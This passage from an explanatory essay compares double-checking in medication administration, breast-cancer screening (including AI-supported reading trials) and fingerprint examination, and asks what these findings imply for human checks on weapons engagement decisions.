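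Double-checking was optional for the other 1,577 doses, and nurses did it for about a quarter of them. PCHSS's *Let me double check. Or, maybe, let me not…* reports 29 errors per 100 doses with an optional check and 37 without. Nurses may check more carefully when they have decided that a dose needs it. But the nurses who chose to check may also have been more careful in general, so the check itself may not explain the difference.

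Staff can meet a two-signature rule without making two independent judgements. In the children's wards described in *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, nurses made primed checks to satisfy such a rule, and the researchers called the process "performative at best". One nurse saw no reason to repeat the whole procedure for a dose that hadn't changed in three shifts. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, list interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms and the lack of a second nurse among the obstacles. They recommend reserving the requirement for riskier situations and providing enough staff to meet it.

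Checking is even harder in emergencies. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* identified 29 errors that nurses could still have caught at the double check, and all of them reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses checked the step containing the error but missed it. In the other 15, their check evidently didn't cover that step.

A randomised simulation trial published in March 2026 tested independent checks directly, with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals and 640 opportunities to detect an error. Nurses checking alone found 66.3% of errors, and pairs checking independently found 77.7%. The whole benefit came from nurses with at least five years' experience, among whom individuals found 63.2% and pairs found 82.5%. Among newer nurses, individuals found 73.0% and pairs found 67.0%, a difference that could be due to chance.

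The trial also found signs of social loafing. Newer nurses detected 26% more errors when they checked alone than when they checked first in a pair. People in the Berlin experiments also checked less when they had a partner. An armed force that gave the second check to its most junior operators might therefore gain little, even if the checks were independent.

### Two radiologists, or one radiologist and a computer

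Many breast-screening programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* explains that the two read independently and a consensus conference or an arbitrator may then settle the result. So one radiologist's suspicion can start a review without the woman automatically being recalled for more tests.

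The review stage helps keep false alarms down. In *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, a study of 257,671 Danish mammograms, the first reader detected 63.7% of cancers and correctly cleared 97.8% of healthy women. Double reading with arbitration detected 73.9% and correctly cleared 97.9%. Double reading with arbitration thus found more cancers without adding false alarms, which neither of the simple firing rules in the earlier arithmetic could do.

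Even so, two readers missed about a quarter of the cancers. The table compares this result with those for fingerprints and the 2026 nursing trial. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

| What people missed | One person | Two people | Two people if independent | Share of first misses repeated | Implied b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching fingerprints | 5.3% | 0.85% | 0.3% | 16% | 0.11 |
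| Planted drug errors | 33.7% | 22.3% | 11.4% | 66% | 0.49 |
| Breast cancers | 36.3% | 26.1% | 13.2% | 72% | 0.56 |

These values of b are rough. The nurses' figure includes loafing as well as shared causes of error. The radiologists' figure includes tumours that were not yet visible on the X-ray, and may include cancers that one reader spotted but arbitrators dismissed. All three rows concern misses, which correspond to a crew failing to recognise hostile aircraft. The closest equivalent of a wrong shot is a false fingerprint match, and no second examiner repeated one.

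A radiologist may share fewer causes of error with software than with another radiologist. Interval cancers appear between screenings, after radiologists have passed a woman's mammogram as clear. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that one commercial program recognises about half of these cancers on those same mammograms. That share depends partly on how readily the program flags a mammogram.

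A Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, this program scored each examination for risk. One radiologist read those with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores. The radiologists could see the program's assessment, but they made the decisions. Swedish screening programmes normally settle doubtful cases in a consensus meeting.

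Gommers and colleagues (January 2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report that AI-supported reading detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without AI. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that radiologists using AI had 44% less reading to do. That is about 1.1 readings per woman instead of two.

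AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading. An estimated 1.6 cancers per 1,000 appeared later in the AI-supported group and 1.8 in the standard group, a 12% reduction that was not statistically significant. Most of the improvement therefore came from finding additional cancers at screening, some of which might not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Most of these additional cancers were small but invasive, which suggests that finding them early was useful.

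The trial gave radiologists the program's advice and also moved second readings to the riskiest cases, so its results can't separate the effects of the two changes. It doesn't show that a second human is unnecessary or that priming is harmless. If the program wrongly gives a cancer a low score, only one radiologist sees the image, and that radiologist also sees the reassuring score. This weakness would matter more in combat, where a weapons system that assigned second checkers this way would give the least scrutiny to the misidentifications it rated most certain.

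Another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, avoided this problem by keeping both radiologists and adding the AI as a third reader, whose results they couldn't see. If the AI's score passed a set threshold, the case went to the consensus conference even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This worked better than ordinary double reading. Maven's consistency checks could prompt a human review in the same way.

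### What carries over to weapons decisions

The most obvious difference between these settings and lethal engagement is time. Each double check in Westbrook and colleagues' hospital took an average of 6.4 minutes, while the Vincennes shot down Flight 655 less than eight minutes after it took off. Fingerprint examiners had several weeks to finish their test. The results therefore apply better to planned strikes on buildings than to air defence. Before a planned strike, two analysts could work separately, as under the EU's biometric rule. The resuscitation study is a closer guide to air defence.

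The fingerprint results also depend on examiners being allowed not to decide. In the 2025 study, they called the comparison inconclusive or the latent print unusable for about a third of the matching pairs and 30% of the non-matching ones. An operator watching an aircraft approach can also say that they can't identify it, but the crew must still decide whether to fire.

Mistakes also have different consequences. A woman whom radiologists recall unnecessarily has more tests and an anxious wait, so screening programmes can act on one reader's suspicion. Mayfield was eventually released. A missile crew may be unable to undo the harm from either shooting the wrong target or failing to identify an attacker, and none of the three fields offers an error rate that would be acceptable for both kinds of mistake in combat.

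Unlike a tumour, an enemy can learn which signs persuade both checkers and imitate them, for example by sending a civil transponder code. Two checkers who were nearly independent in peacetime could then make the same mistake, and the immediate danger is that they let an attacker through. Deception also endangers airliners and friendly jets indirectly when crews stop trusting genuine signals, as Admiral Crowe's argument about Flight 655's transponder shows.

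The research method transfers to engagement decisions better than the error rates. Researchers can measure how well second checks on fingerprints work because they know whose finger made each print. Armed forces often learn an aircraft's identity later from flight plans, transponder records or their own pilots, and could replay the recorded tracks to operators in a simulator. If 20 operators separately judged each difficult track, without knowing how many were friendly, analysts could calculate how often any two would make the same mistake. They could also measure the effect of priming by showing some operators the first operator's answer on the same tracks.
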